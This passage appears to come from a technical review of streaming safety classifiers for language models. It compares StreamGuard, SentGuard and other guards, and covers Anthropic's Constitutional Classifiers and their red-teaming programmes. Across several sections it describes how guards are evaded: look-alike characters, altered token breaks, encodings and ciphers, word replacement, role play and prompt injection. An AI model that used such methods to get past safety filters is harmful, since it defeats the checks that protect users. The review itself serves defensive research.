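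StreamGuard's measured gains over Qwen3Guard-Stream are small. Over six English test sets of answers, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9, compared with 80.4 for Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size in strict mode and 81.0 for the 4-billion-parameter version. On the 813 answers used for timing, StreamGuard acted before the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, compared with 89.9% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and missed 4.9% rather than 7.9%, a difference of about 24 answers. The two classifiers flagged nearly the same share of harmless answers on XSTest, 4.5% and 4.6%, so at least on that test StreamGuard was not stopping more answers indiscriminately. In the timing test, however, 91% of the marked sentences were at the very start of the answer, so the results are weak evidence of whether StreamGuard can forecast harm several paragraphs ahead.

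The forecast also depends on which model writes the continuations. The classifier acted on time in 93.8% of cases when the developers used only Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model, and in 85.9% when they used only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Using the worst continuation's score instead of the average raised timely stops to 95.1%, but it also raised false positives on XSTest from 4.5% to 6.8%. If the guarded model continues answers quite differently from any of the four models, perhaps because a user has persuaded it to adopt an unusual format, the forecast would be less reliable, though the paper does not test this.

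Another limitation is that StreamGuard may rely heavily on the request when it makes a forecast, because it had no training examples of a harmless-looking request leading to a harmful answer. Its developers sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because all the harmful answers in their training data came from such prompts. Harmful answers to harmless prompts are also scarce in FineHarm, where only 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers followed a prompt without harmful intent. This limitation matters for attempts at reconstruction, in which each request could look harmless.

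*Predict, Don't React* presents the method as easier to move between model families because its targets belong to pieces of text, not token positions. The developers reused targets made for Llama to train classifiers based on Google's Gemma and on Qwen. A Gemma version with 1 billion parameters averaged 81.3 on the answer tests and missed only 3.5% of the timing answers. The smallest Gemma version did much worse, flagging 11.6% of harmless XSTest answers. The advantage over boundary labels seems smaller than the paper suggests, since a developer could also record a boundary as a position in the text. Each finished classifier still has its own tokenizer, so an operator using it with another model family has to convert the stream, as with Qwen3Guard-Stream.

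The classifiers in the paper's speed tests took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took 97% of the time that Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model needs to write a token, so it could only just keep up. It took less than 10% of the time that the slower 70-billion-parameter model needs.

### Judging a sentence at a time: SentGuard

Yu and colleagues' system holds back "sentences" for SentGuard to check. The software also splits text at commas, so these average only about ten tokens, and the first two contain roughly 20. The splitter makes no allowance for abbreviations, decimal numbers, web addresses or code. By the paper's definition, text without the expected punctuation would stay in the buffer until the answer ended, which would delay the output but would not expose the user to unchecked text.

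The training data, StreamSafe, consists of about 62,000 conversations. Roughly 9,000 are complete, and the rest are unfinished versions cut from them. For each harmful answer, the annotations mark the first sentence with evidence of harm. Versions that end before that sentence are labeled safe, while the full answer and versions that end at that sentence or shortly after it are labeled unsafe. A third label, "uncertain", covers text with warning signs but too little evidence to decide. In their main tests, Yu and colleagues treated "uncertain" as a reason to stop.

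Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within two of these short sentences. It wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point, with rates from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF, a set of answers to potentially harmful requests. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard caught 89% of harmful answers within two sentences, while the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 53% and had a similar false-positive rate of 4.0%. SentGuard's lead was even larger on StreamSafe, but it had trained on other conversations from that dataset. SentGuard and the non-streaming Qwen3Guard were about equally accurate on complete answers, with average F1 scores of 88.7 and 88.5.

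Early detection is not always correct, however. The measure counts any stop within two sentences as a success, even if the harmful part comes much later. On WildGuardTest, SentGuard stopped harmful answers after reading an average of 4.7% of their tokens. It may have recognised harm that had already appeared, or reacted to the request and the first signs that the model was complying. It is instructed to judge only the answer so far, but it also receives the request. The same uncertainty applies to Li and colleagues' 18%.

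SentGuard has 4 billion parameters, and training it took two hours on one data-centre chip. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training with models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, the share of harmful StreamSafe answers caught in the first sentence stayed between 53.8% and 54.6%. A larger model alone is therefore unlikely to raise that share much.

The added delay stays at 36 milliseconds only while SentGuard checks a sentence faster than the guarded model writes one. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes ten tokens in about 31 milliseconds, and the total added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These estimates exclude the user's wait while the model writes the first sentence.

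### When the harm emerges gradually

In the earlier example, an answer about a private person gives her name, then her street, and much later the hours when her house is empty. All four classifiers take in the request and the answer so far, so they do not lose the name as a product with a short overlap does. But the training text was limited to 2,048 tokens for SentGuard, 4,096 for the Streaming Content Monitor and 8,192 for StreamGuard, and none of the papers tests how accuracy changes beyond those lengths.

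None of the papers tests an answer like this one, so the middle column of the table is inferred from how each classifier was trained. The last column lists the closest evidence.

| Classifier | Where it would probably stop this answer | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | After several words about the hours, if it scores them as harmful | FineHarm, where harmful words occur fairly evenly throughout answers |
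| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Partway through the hours | Answers with written reasoning: 67% detected within 128 tokens |
| StreamGuard | Perhaps after the street, otherwise at the hours | The 9% of timing answers (about 73) that turn harmful after the first sentence |
| SentGuard | After the model writes the hours, but before the user receives them | StreamSafe: 55% caught within one sentence, 90% within two, over 99% within six |

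The monitor's training is least suited to harm that exists only in the combination of sentences. Li and colleagues discarded harmful answers in which no sentence was marked harmful, and about 1,200 harmful answers dropped out at that stage. These may well include the best examples of such harm. However, the monitor stops an answer after four high-scoring tokens anywhere in it, so scattered signs of harm can add up, but so can false alarms in a long harmless answer. Qwen3Guard-Stream instead requires two consecutive high-scoring tokens.

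Qwen3Guard-Stream's labels suit the example better, because each prefix the labelling model judged included all the earlier details. If the model recognised the combination as unsafe, it could correctly mark the hours as the point where the answer became unsafe. By then the user might already have received the first words about the hours, unless the operator held text back.

StreamGuard could act first, but only if many of the continuations were harmful. If 3 of 16 included the hours, the target once the answer had given the street would be about 0.19, well below the classifier's usual threshold of 0.5. Once the answer contains the hours, every continuation contains them too, so the target should be close to 1. In principle, forecasting sometimes catches gradual harm earlier than finding the boundary does, and otherwise works about as well.

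SentGuard's system would at least withhold the hours if the classifier recognised the combination. The "uncertain" label might stop the answer earlier, but it could also block a harmless answer that mentions someone's street.

In all four cases, language models produced most of the training labels or made the judgements behind them. If the judging model fails to recognise harm because it is spread thinly or written in code, the label is "safe" and the classifier learns to let similar text through. Forecasting does not solve this, because a coded answer will probably have coded continuations, and StreamGuard's targets would be low if Qwen3Guard could not recognise the harm in them.

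### No tests against deliberate disguise

None of the four papers tests text designed to get past the classifier. Some of the test sets include answers to jailbreak prompts, and Li and colleagues produced part of FineHarm using prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. But those prompts target the model that writes the answer, and when they work, the harmful answer is usually in ordinary language.

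Zhao and colleagues come closest by testing a complete system. Qwen3Guard-Stream guarded a small Qwen3 model on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. When it flagged an answer, the system went back and steered the model towards a safer continuation, making up to five attempts. The share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judging model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to another. With the model's written reasoning switched on, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0% according to the first judging model. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average, or 101 with reasoning.

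Those are large improvements against people trying to make a model misbehave, but the prompts were fixed in advance, so nobody could adjust them after finding out what the classifier caught. The two judges also disagreed by ten points about the final result, which is more than most of the differences in accuracy between the classifiers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing, obfuscation or context manipulation may get past Qwen3Guard, but they do not measure how often.

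## Tests of guard models on altered spelling, token breaks and encoded text

Researchers have tested classifiers on odd spelling, unusual token breaks and encoded text, but only in complete prompts and documents, not in answers that a model was still writing. The results are still relevant to streaming because prompt and answer classifiers process text in much the same way.

### How a small change reaches the classifier

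A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, in which a common word is often a single token. If someone changes one letter, the altered word is probably not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into several shorter tokens. The classifier looks up a learned list of numbers for each token, and the lists for the new tokens need not resemble the list for the original word. The classifier can treat the two spellings alike only if it learned the connection in training, where there may have been few examples. A human reader can usually recognize the word from its appearance and the rest of the sentence.

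Some changes to text are invisible to the reader. Homoglyphs, for example, are characters that look alike but have different codes in Unicode, the international standard for representing text. *Data interference* (2025), a paper on flaws in text collections, notes that homoglyphs can disrupt hate-speech detection.

Token breaks can also vary when the characters stay the same. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not hold a break, so the word can be divided in 2^(n−1) ways if the vocabulary contains all the pieces. A ten-letter word has 512 possible divisions. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that a tokenizer normally picks one standard division and that models normally train only on that one.

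The service's tokenizer decides how a user's text is split into tokens, so a user can change the split only by changing the characters. A model chooses its own tokens when it writes an answer, and it can write an ordinary word in unusual pieces without changing how the text looks. An operator can restore the standard tokens by converting the answer to text first, as with Qwen3Guard-Stream, but this does not work for a probe that reads the model's own activations.

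### Typing errors and linear probes

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at the end of the user's message. They added about three ordinary typing errors per message, such as a neighbouring key or a wrong punctuation mark. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4% without the errors.

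The probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before. The chance that a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one dropped from 99.8% to 99.25%. Most of the loss came from malicious prompts whose scores fell below a fixed threshold, and David and colleagues found that moving the threshold could not restore both original error rates.

They traced the problem by measuring how far an error turned the activation vector at each token. At the mistyped token, the vector turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average. For comparison, the vectors at the ends of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart. About ten tokens after the error, the effect had shrunk to less than 15% of its original size. The errors they tested left the number of tokens unchanged, so even swapping one token for another can disturb a probe.

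The disturbance fades, so a probe can avoid much of it by reading the activations a little later. When the model processed a short fixed text after the user's message and the probe read the activations there, the loss fell from 12 points to 0.6. Training the probe on mistyped examples still left a loss of 3.7 points. Errors in every second word were harder because no stretch of the message was clean. The best designs that read the whole message lost about 3.8 points, and one that averaged over all the message's tokens lost 16.8.

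A probe that scores every token in a stream scores most of them some distance from any single error, so isolated errors should matter less. But if the service releases each token as soon as the probe has scored it, the release of a misspelt word depends on the score that the misspelling disturbs most.

Unfamiliar material lowered probes' scores more than typing errors did. When David and colleagues tested probes on a dataset left out of training, without adding errors, the same ranking measure fell from 99.8% to between 81% and 92%.

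### Baszta: reversing six kinds of alteration

Baszta is a small Polish classifier from the software company Billennium, with 124 million parameters and five categories of harm. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the classifier on them with and without a normalisation step that needs no training. The step replaces Greek and Cyrillic look-alikes, rejoins spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters and turns substituted symbols back into letters.

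The score is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts. The last two columns show how many of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions on individual categories changed when the prompts were altered.

| Alteration | Score | Score after normalisation | Decisions changed | Changed after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
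| Symbols in place of letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Removed accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Normalisation recovered 6.9 points on average (before rounding), about three-quarters of the points lost to the alterations. With five decisions for each of 520 prompts, the number of changed decisions fell from about 225 to about 80. Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accents because software would have to guess them and the classifier already performed well without them.

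The changed decisions are a steadier measure than the overall score. One of the five categories, vulgar language, has only four positive examples in the test set but counts for a fifth of the score. If the classifier went from catching all four to catching two, with no false positives in that category, the category's F1 would fall from 1 to 0.67, and the overall score would fall by almost 7 points. Neither measure gives the number of harmful prompts that got through, because a changed decision can go in either direction and another category may still flag the prompt.

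Górski and colleagues call their test "a partly closed loop" because they generated the alterations themselves, the normalisation step was built to reverse such changes, and the classifier's training had included three of the six alterations. They conclude that normalisation works against alterations they can generate, which is different from working against an attacker who adapts to it. The heavy combination still changed 7.8% of decisions after normalisation, which supports their caution.

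*PL-Guard* (2025), an independent Polish test set, might have given a fairer result. It includes 900 altered texts, each with 1 to 20 random changes that imitate typing and scanning errors. But Górski and colleagues excluded it from their evaluation after discovering that its data had entered Baszta's training set.

All 520 prompts in the main test were harmful, so it could not show whether normalisation causes false positives. Baszta flagged 5.5% of safe text at the same threshold settings, but on other data and without normalisation.

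### Reflex-Guard: decoding and a very low threshold

Encoded text is a more extreme case because it retains almost none of the original wording for a classifier to recognise. Reflex-Guard screens prompts before they reach the model. It finds encoded passages, decodes them, and converts the result into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier turns the list into a score between 0 and 1, and by default the system blocks prompts that score 0.25 or higher.

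Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested *Reflex-Guard* on 100 harmful prompts in one common encoding. With decoding, the system caught all 100, with an average score of 0.63. Without it, the system caught 7, with an average score of 0.09. Decoding added less than 0.1 milliseconds. The comparison shows that the classifier could not read the encoding by itself, but the perfect result covers only an encoding that the developers had already written a decoder for.

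Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 structured prompts at its default threshold, and their average score was 0.05. These prompts use a form of interleaving that places a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame, such as research or teaching. The system's 384 numbers are an average over all the tokens in the prompt, so harmless framing can dilute the harmful part, which helps explain the failure.

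At a threshold of 0.03, the system caught all 60 prompts. The share caught fell quickly as the threshold rose, to 75% at 0.04, 33% at 0.06 and none at 0.07. Ahmed and colleagues also write that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which cannot be right if a threshold of 0.03 caught them all.

The cost in false positives is similarly unclear. Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. Yet they also report that, at the default threshold, 95.2% of the prompts the same classifier flagged were harmful, and that it caught 95.9% of the harmful ones. For the test set they describe, with 2,568 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, this implies

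2,568 × 0.959 × (1/0.952 − 1) ≈ 124

false positives, or about 6% of the harmless prompts. A lower threshold flags everything that a higher one does, and possibly more. Both results therefore cannot hold for the same classifier and the same prompts. Perhaps they come from different test data, but the paper does not explain the difference.

Even if the figure of zero is correct, the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 0.15%. Ahmed and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing these scores, and the gap between 0.027 and 0.03 is narrow. The harmless prompts came from a general collection of questions and tasks. A better test would use harmless requests from researchers and teachers, whose prompts are framed like the structured ones. Until someone runs that test, an operator should assume that the lower threshold flags some harmless requests and measure how many on real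 traffic.

### SelfGrader and Llama Guard under altered token breaks

SelfGrader uses a language model as the classifier, but does not rely on the verdict the model would write. In the main version, the model grades a prompt from 0 to 100, and the software reads the probability of each possible grade and computes the average. It does this once for how malicious the prompt is (s⁺) and once for how benign (s⁻), and combines the two:

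s = ½ s⁺ + ½ (100 − s⁻).

SelfGrader would give a prompt with a malicious grade of 70 and a benign grade of 20 a score of 75, above the threshold of 50. Graded examples in the instructions illustrate the scale. Without them, the share of jailbreak prompts that got past SelfGrader rose from 2.5% to 70%.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the SelfGrader guard with Llama Guard and SelfDefend on six collections of jailbreak prompts, then repeats the test with characters inserted to change the token breaks. Llama Guard is Meta's guard model, and the paper cites the original 2023 version. SelfDefend asks a language model to point out the parts of a prompt that break a policy.

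| Guard | Pass rate | Pass rate, altered breaks | Successful attacks | Successful attacks, altered breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70.05% | 90.48% | 9.20% | 6.72% |
| SelfDefend | 43.69% | 43.06% | 6.29% | 3.76% |
| SelfGrader | 2.51% | 2.18% | 0.11% | 0.36% |

The pass rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that the guard let through to the model. The table lists the share that led to harmful answers separately, as successful attacks. The guarded model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, refused most of the prompts by itself, and only about 10% succeeded without a guard. A version of Llama Guard that also checked the answer had a pass rate of 98.3% on the unaltered prompts, but most of the answers it let through were harmless.

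Altering the token breaks raised Llama Guard's pass rate by 20 points, but the share of successful attacks fell. The inserted characters probably also made the prompts less effective against the guarded model, though this is a guess because Zhang and colleagues do not report how the altered prompts performed without a guard. An alteration that gets a request past a classifier can also make the request less likely to work, so a higher pass rate does not necessarily mean more successful attacks.

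The 90% and 2% pass rates overstate the effect of token breaks, because SelfGrader was already far better on the unaltered prompts. Of the three guards, only Llama Guard was clearly sensitive to the change; SelfDefend's pass rate also barely moved. SelfGrader wrongly blocked an average of 1.9% of prompts across four harmless sets, compared with 1.4% for Llama Guard, so its advantage did not come from blocking far more harmless prompts.

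SelfGrader did less well against three methods that rewrite a prompt in response to feedback. The average pass rate was 8.3%, and the rate for one method was 20%. SelfGrader's results also depend on the grading model. With an older model, Vicuna, and a scale of only ten grades, the pass rate on the six unaltered collections was 18.5%.

### Training with varied token breaks

Normalisation is meant to remove unusual token breaks before the classifier receives the text. Steger and colleagues instead trained models to tolerate these breaks by splitting the same training text into tokens in many ways. They tested this on question answering and did not include guard models.

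Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on questions about the letters in words. When trained with standard token breaks, it answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly, but accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the researchers placed the breaks in the same questions at random. Training with varied breaks almost eliminated this loss at the stronger settings, and accuracy on standard text stayed between about 93% and 96%. The finished model needs no extra computation to run.

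Steger and colleagues also searched for the token breaks that would do the most damage. These cut the accuracy of the conventionally trained model from 94% to 6.1%. The best of the models trained with varied breaks still answered 69.6% correctly, but it lost about 25 points, so good results on random breaks do not guarantee good results on breaks chosen to cause errors.

Questions about letters are unusually sensitive to token breaks, so these losses probably overstate the effect on a safety classifier. On six sets of more general questions, a conventionally trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost about 2 to 7 points under random token breaks. A guard model's losses may be closer to that range, because its task depends more on meaning than on spelling.

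This training could be a useful addition to a streaming classifier that takes the guarded model's own tokens as input, since it avoids the delay of waiting for a whole word and splitting it into tokens again. It would not help with encoded text, where the characters have changed.

### What normalisation can damage

The case for normalisation is strongest for simple, known changes. It takes little computation, it can protect an existing classifier without retraining, and in the Baszta test it completely undid the look-alike characters. Some of the best evidence on its side effects comes from research on detectors of AI-written text, which are not safety classifiers but have to handle the same altered characters.

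Unicode's standard normalisation procedures convert equivalent characters to one form. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector, explains that they do not merge look-alikes from different alphabets, because Unicode treats these as separate characters. Software needs an additional table of characters to replace. The paper also reports that normalising incoming text helped, but normalising the training data removed the altered examples the detector could have learned from.

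A longer table of confusable characters can remove more substitutions but also cause more false accusations. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared a short, selected table with Unicode's full list. The full list removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but it did not restore detection. It also increased false accusations on unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the short table increased them for none.

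The same risk applies to an answer in Russian or Greek, where replacing letters with Latin look-alikes would produce words that exist in no language. Collapsing spaces changes the meaning of some program code, and turning digits back into letters can corrupt chemical formulas and part numbers. Baszta's normalisation step leaves web addresses, e-mail addresses and numbers alone for similar reasons. Programs also contain a lot of legitimate encoded data, such as images and security certificates, which may decode to nothing readable. Even when the service normalises only the classifier's copy, the classifier can misjudge the damaged text.

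An operator could score both the original text and the normalised copy and act on the higher score. This protects against normalisation hiding harm that was plain in the original, but it roughly doubles the work and can add false alarms.

### Decoding text that is still arriving

Software can decode a prompt with the full text available, but it has to start decoding a streamed answer before the answer is complete. It can replace look-alike characters one at a time as they arrive, but to rejoin a word split by spaces it must wait for the rest of the word. Encoded text takes longer still, because the first few decoded characters carry too little meaning to judge, and the software may not yet be able to identify the encoding.

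Encoded text is harder to check in chunks. If it needed three times as many tokens per word as ordinary English, NVIDIA's default chunk would hold about 50 words instead of 150, and the overlap would hold only about 12. A chunk could also begin partway through an encoded unit and decode to nonsense, so the decoder has to carry its position over from one chunk to the next, much as Frost's pattern filter does.

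Later text can change how earlier text should be normalised. A classifier that has stored its work on the earlier version then has to reprocess everything after the change. Holding text back until the decoder finishes keeps unchecked encoded text from the user, but a long encoded passage could delay the answer considerably, even when the passage is harmless.

Results on prompts may also overstate or understate how well a classifier would handle answers. A person can alter a prompt with simple software, whereas the guarded model has to write the disguised answer itself and may make mistakes that spoil it. A long answer gives the classifier more chances to detect a problem, but the classifier has to make its early decisions from only part of the answer.

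A classifier may recognise an encoding more easily if it can also read the conversation in which the user asked for it. But the user can invent a new code in that conversation, and theorems about filters weaker than the models they guard suggest that no list of decoders can be complete.

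## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier that cannot decode an invented code may still recognise that a user is setting one up. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic system that relies partly on this. An input classifier reads the conversation up to the user's latest message and blocks any attempt to arrange coded communication, even for a harmless cipher puzzle. A streaming output classifier reads the model's answer but not the conversation that led to it.

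Anthropic has since replaced this design. The tests are still useful because Anthropic paid people to defeat the classifiers and let them adapt their attacks as they learned what worked, whereas the published tests of Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard used fixed prompts.

### From written rules to training data

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of topics to block and topics to allow. The published example, which concerns chemical weapons, restricts topics such as obtaining and producing tightly controlled chemicals, and permits topics such as school chemistry and cleaning products. It also permits counterfeiting and computer hacking, because these classifiers are meant to catch only chemical-weapons content.

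Sharma and colleagues turned the list into training data. A language model trained to help with any request wrote questions on the listed topics, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out refusals. The researchers then made variants of the remaining text by translating, paraphrasing, rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes. They also added harmless questions and answers collected from contractors.

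Labelling each example before disguising it helps with disguised text, because no model has to recognise the harm in the disguised version to label it. By contrast, the labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard depend on a model judging the text as it stands. Anthropic's classifiers still learn only from the kinds of disguise that the developers thought to include. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved as they added more kinds of transformation.

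Adding examples of permitted topics improved detection by more than 40%, even though those examples contain no attacks. A classifier that recognises ordinary chemistry gives it lower scores, so the operator can lower the threshold to catch more harmful answers without blocking more harmless ones.

### Predicting the whole answer's harm at every token

The output classifier is a language model with an added layer that produces a score after every token. Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the full answer. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

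L = λ·L_text + ℓ(y, p_1) + ℓ(y, p_2) + … + ℓ(y, p_T),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer, y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the predicted probability of harm after t tokens. The penalty ℓ is −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one. L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, with weight λ, and acts as a brake on overfitting.

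Labels of this kind teach the classifier to forecast whether an answer will turn out to be harmful. If 30% of the training answers that begin a certain way turn out to be harmful, a prediction of 0.3 gives the lowest average penalty for that opening. *Predict, Don't React* objects that such labels mark innocent openings as unsafe, but harmless answers with the same opening lower the prediction. StreamGuard also learns a forecast, but it uses sampled continuations and the user's request, which this classifier does not.

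The prediction p_t is not simply the score at the latest token. If s_t is that score, then

p_t = (1 − ω)·s_t + ω·max(s_1, …, s_t).

The weight ω rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first, the classifier learns from each token's own score, which keeps training stable. By the end, it learns from the highest score so far. This matches how the service uses it, because a stopped answer stays stopped even if later tokens would have looked harmless.

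Suppose a harmless answer of 100 tokens scores 0.7 at the second token and 0.1 everywhere else. If the penalty depends on each token's own score, it totals about 12. If it depends on the highest score so far, the 0.7 applies to the last 99 tokens, and the total is about 119. Using the highest score so far therefore discourages the isolated spikes that make repeated checks prone to false positives.

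The service uses the simplest stopping rule, a single threshold on each token's score. Sharma and colleagues chose the input and output thresholds together to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within set limits on false positives. One limit was a 0.5-percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Sharma and colleagues had the output classifier score each token because this was simpler to use in a stream, though it lost some accuracy. Both classifiers worked better when they gave their verdict by predicting the next word after a question about the text.

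### The automated test

In the automated test, the classifiers guarded the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues took ten questions about chemical weapons and applied combinations of known jailbreaks, methods from internal red-teaming, and text transformations such as ciphers and translation. They discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training.

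Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic prompts succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The research paper by Sharma and colleagues gives the same results, with the second as "less than 5%", but for 5,681 held-out attempts. These are a harder test because they used techniques missing from the training data. In both accounts, nobody revised a prompt after the classifiers had blocked it.

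The main results come from checking complete answers, so Sharma and colleagues examined whether the output classifier would have stopped a stream in time. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attempts. For each answer that the output classifier had blocked, the researchers cut the text at the token where the score crossed the threshold, and a language model judged whether the text up to that point was already harmful. It judged the text harmful in 117 cases, or about 1.2% of all attempts. If the 4.4% figure counts such cases as blocked, the success rate against a live stream would be closer to 5.6%.

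The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but this is weak reassurance because adding classifiers to a model can hardly make it refuse less. The increase was larger for chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of WildChat conversations about chemistry, on top of the 3.6% that the model refused by itself. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

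Sharma and colleagues put the extra computation at 23.7%, nearly all of it for processing inputs. In the 1,000 exchanges they sampled, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. Both classifiers were built from the same small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the output classifier probably accounts for only about 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. This estimate assumes the output classifier processes each finished answer once, but with caching, streaming should take about the same amount of computation.

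### The first red-teaming programme

Anthropic ran two large red-teaming efforts on different versions of the system. The table combines figures from Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic's post, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025).

| | First programme, announced August 2024 | Public demonstration, 3–10 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype classifiers guarding the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemical-weapons classifiers guarding a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
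| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, from 13,960 users |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours by the 339 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Score needed to pass a question | Half the average for an unguarded model | 42% to 91% of the average for an unguarded model |
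| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |

The first programme lasted two months. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* defined a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. Participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer. For most of the programme, they could submit each report twice, and they learned which answers had passed after the first attempt.

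No report answered all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, but nine reports answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues investigated and found that the service had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. They attributed the apparent jailbreak to this fault, not to the classifier. A user would still have received the text, so testing the classifier alone could have missed a serious weakness.

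The prototype was also impractical, because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. When Sharma and colleagues later applied their improved training method to the same subject, refusals fell to about 1.7%. The improved version let fewer attacks through on a sample of prompts from the programme. But the participants had written those prompts to defeat the prototype, and might have found different ones that defeated the improved version.

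In the same sample, about 14% of the prompts succeeded against the model without classifiers. The prototype's input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the rest.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the classifiers focused on chemical weapons to public testing for a week. An automated grader showed participants whether each answer passed, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Four participants passed all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic estimates that they each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

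Passing every question did not require a universal jailbreak. On the sixth day of the event, The Decoder (2025) reported that someone had passed all eight questions but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne, which helped run the event, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that two of the four winning teams used several separate jailbreaks and one had a universal jailbreak. The remaining team used a single strategy, which Anthropic judged borderline because some questions required substantial changes to it and the last required feeding the model parts of the answer.

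### Why one effort found a universal jailbreak and the other did not

The results are compatible because they concern different classifiers and different sets of questions. Sharma and colleagues published their paper before the demonstration, so their finding of no universal jailbreak covers only the first programme. Anthropic's January 2026 post *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions a bug bounty in which people found a universal jailbreak. That bug bounty must be the demonstration.

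Success was more likely in the demonstration because it had two fewer questions, covered a narrower subject, and gave participants feedback on every attempt. The prototype was probably also harder to beat because it refused so readily, which made it less useful to ordinary users.

Chance could also explain the difference. If the two systems were equally strong and people found universal jailbreaks at random, at the combined rate of one in about 8,400 hours, the chance of finding none in the first programme's 4,720 hours would be e^(−0.56), or about 57%. The counts of zero and one are therefore poor evidence about which system was stronger. Nobody reported a universal jailbreak for the prototype, but one may still have existed.

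### Which strategies worked

The best strategies in the first programme were rewording harmful questions to sound innocent and getting the model to write very long answers. Participants also tried encodings and role play, but no successful report used an established universal jailbreak that left the harmful intent obvious.

Anthropic lists four strategies as the most successful in the demonstration: ciphers and other encodings, role play, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, and prompt injection (planting text that the model treats as instructions). It says participants used the encodings to get past the output classifier. Training the input classifier to block coded communication had therefore not stopped these attacks. Word replacement exploits the separation between the classifiers, since the output classifier does not receive the part of the conversation that explains what the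 innocent words stand for.

### What the grading could miss or overcount

An unguarded model answered each question five times, and a language model compiled the recurring details into a rubric. A typical unguarded answer covers about two-thirds of its rubric, which would be about 8 points on a 12-point rubric. A participant in the first programme would need 4 of those 12 points to pass. The automated test would require only about 2, but a second model also had to classify the answer as addressing the question.

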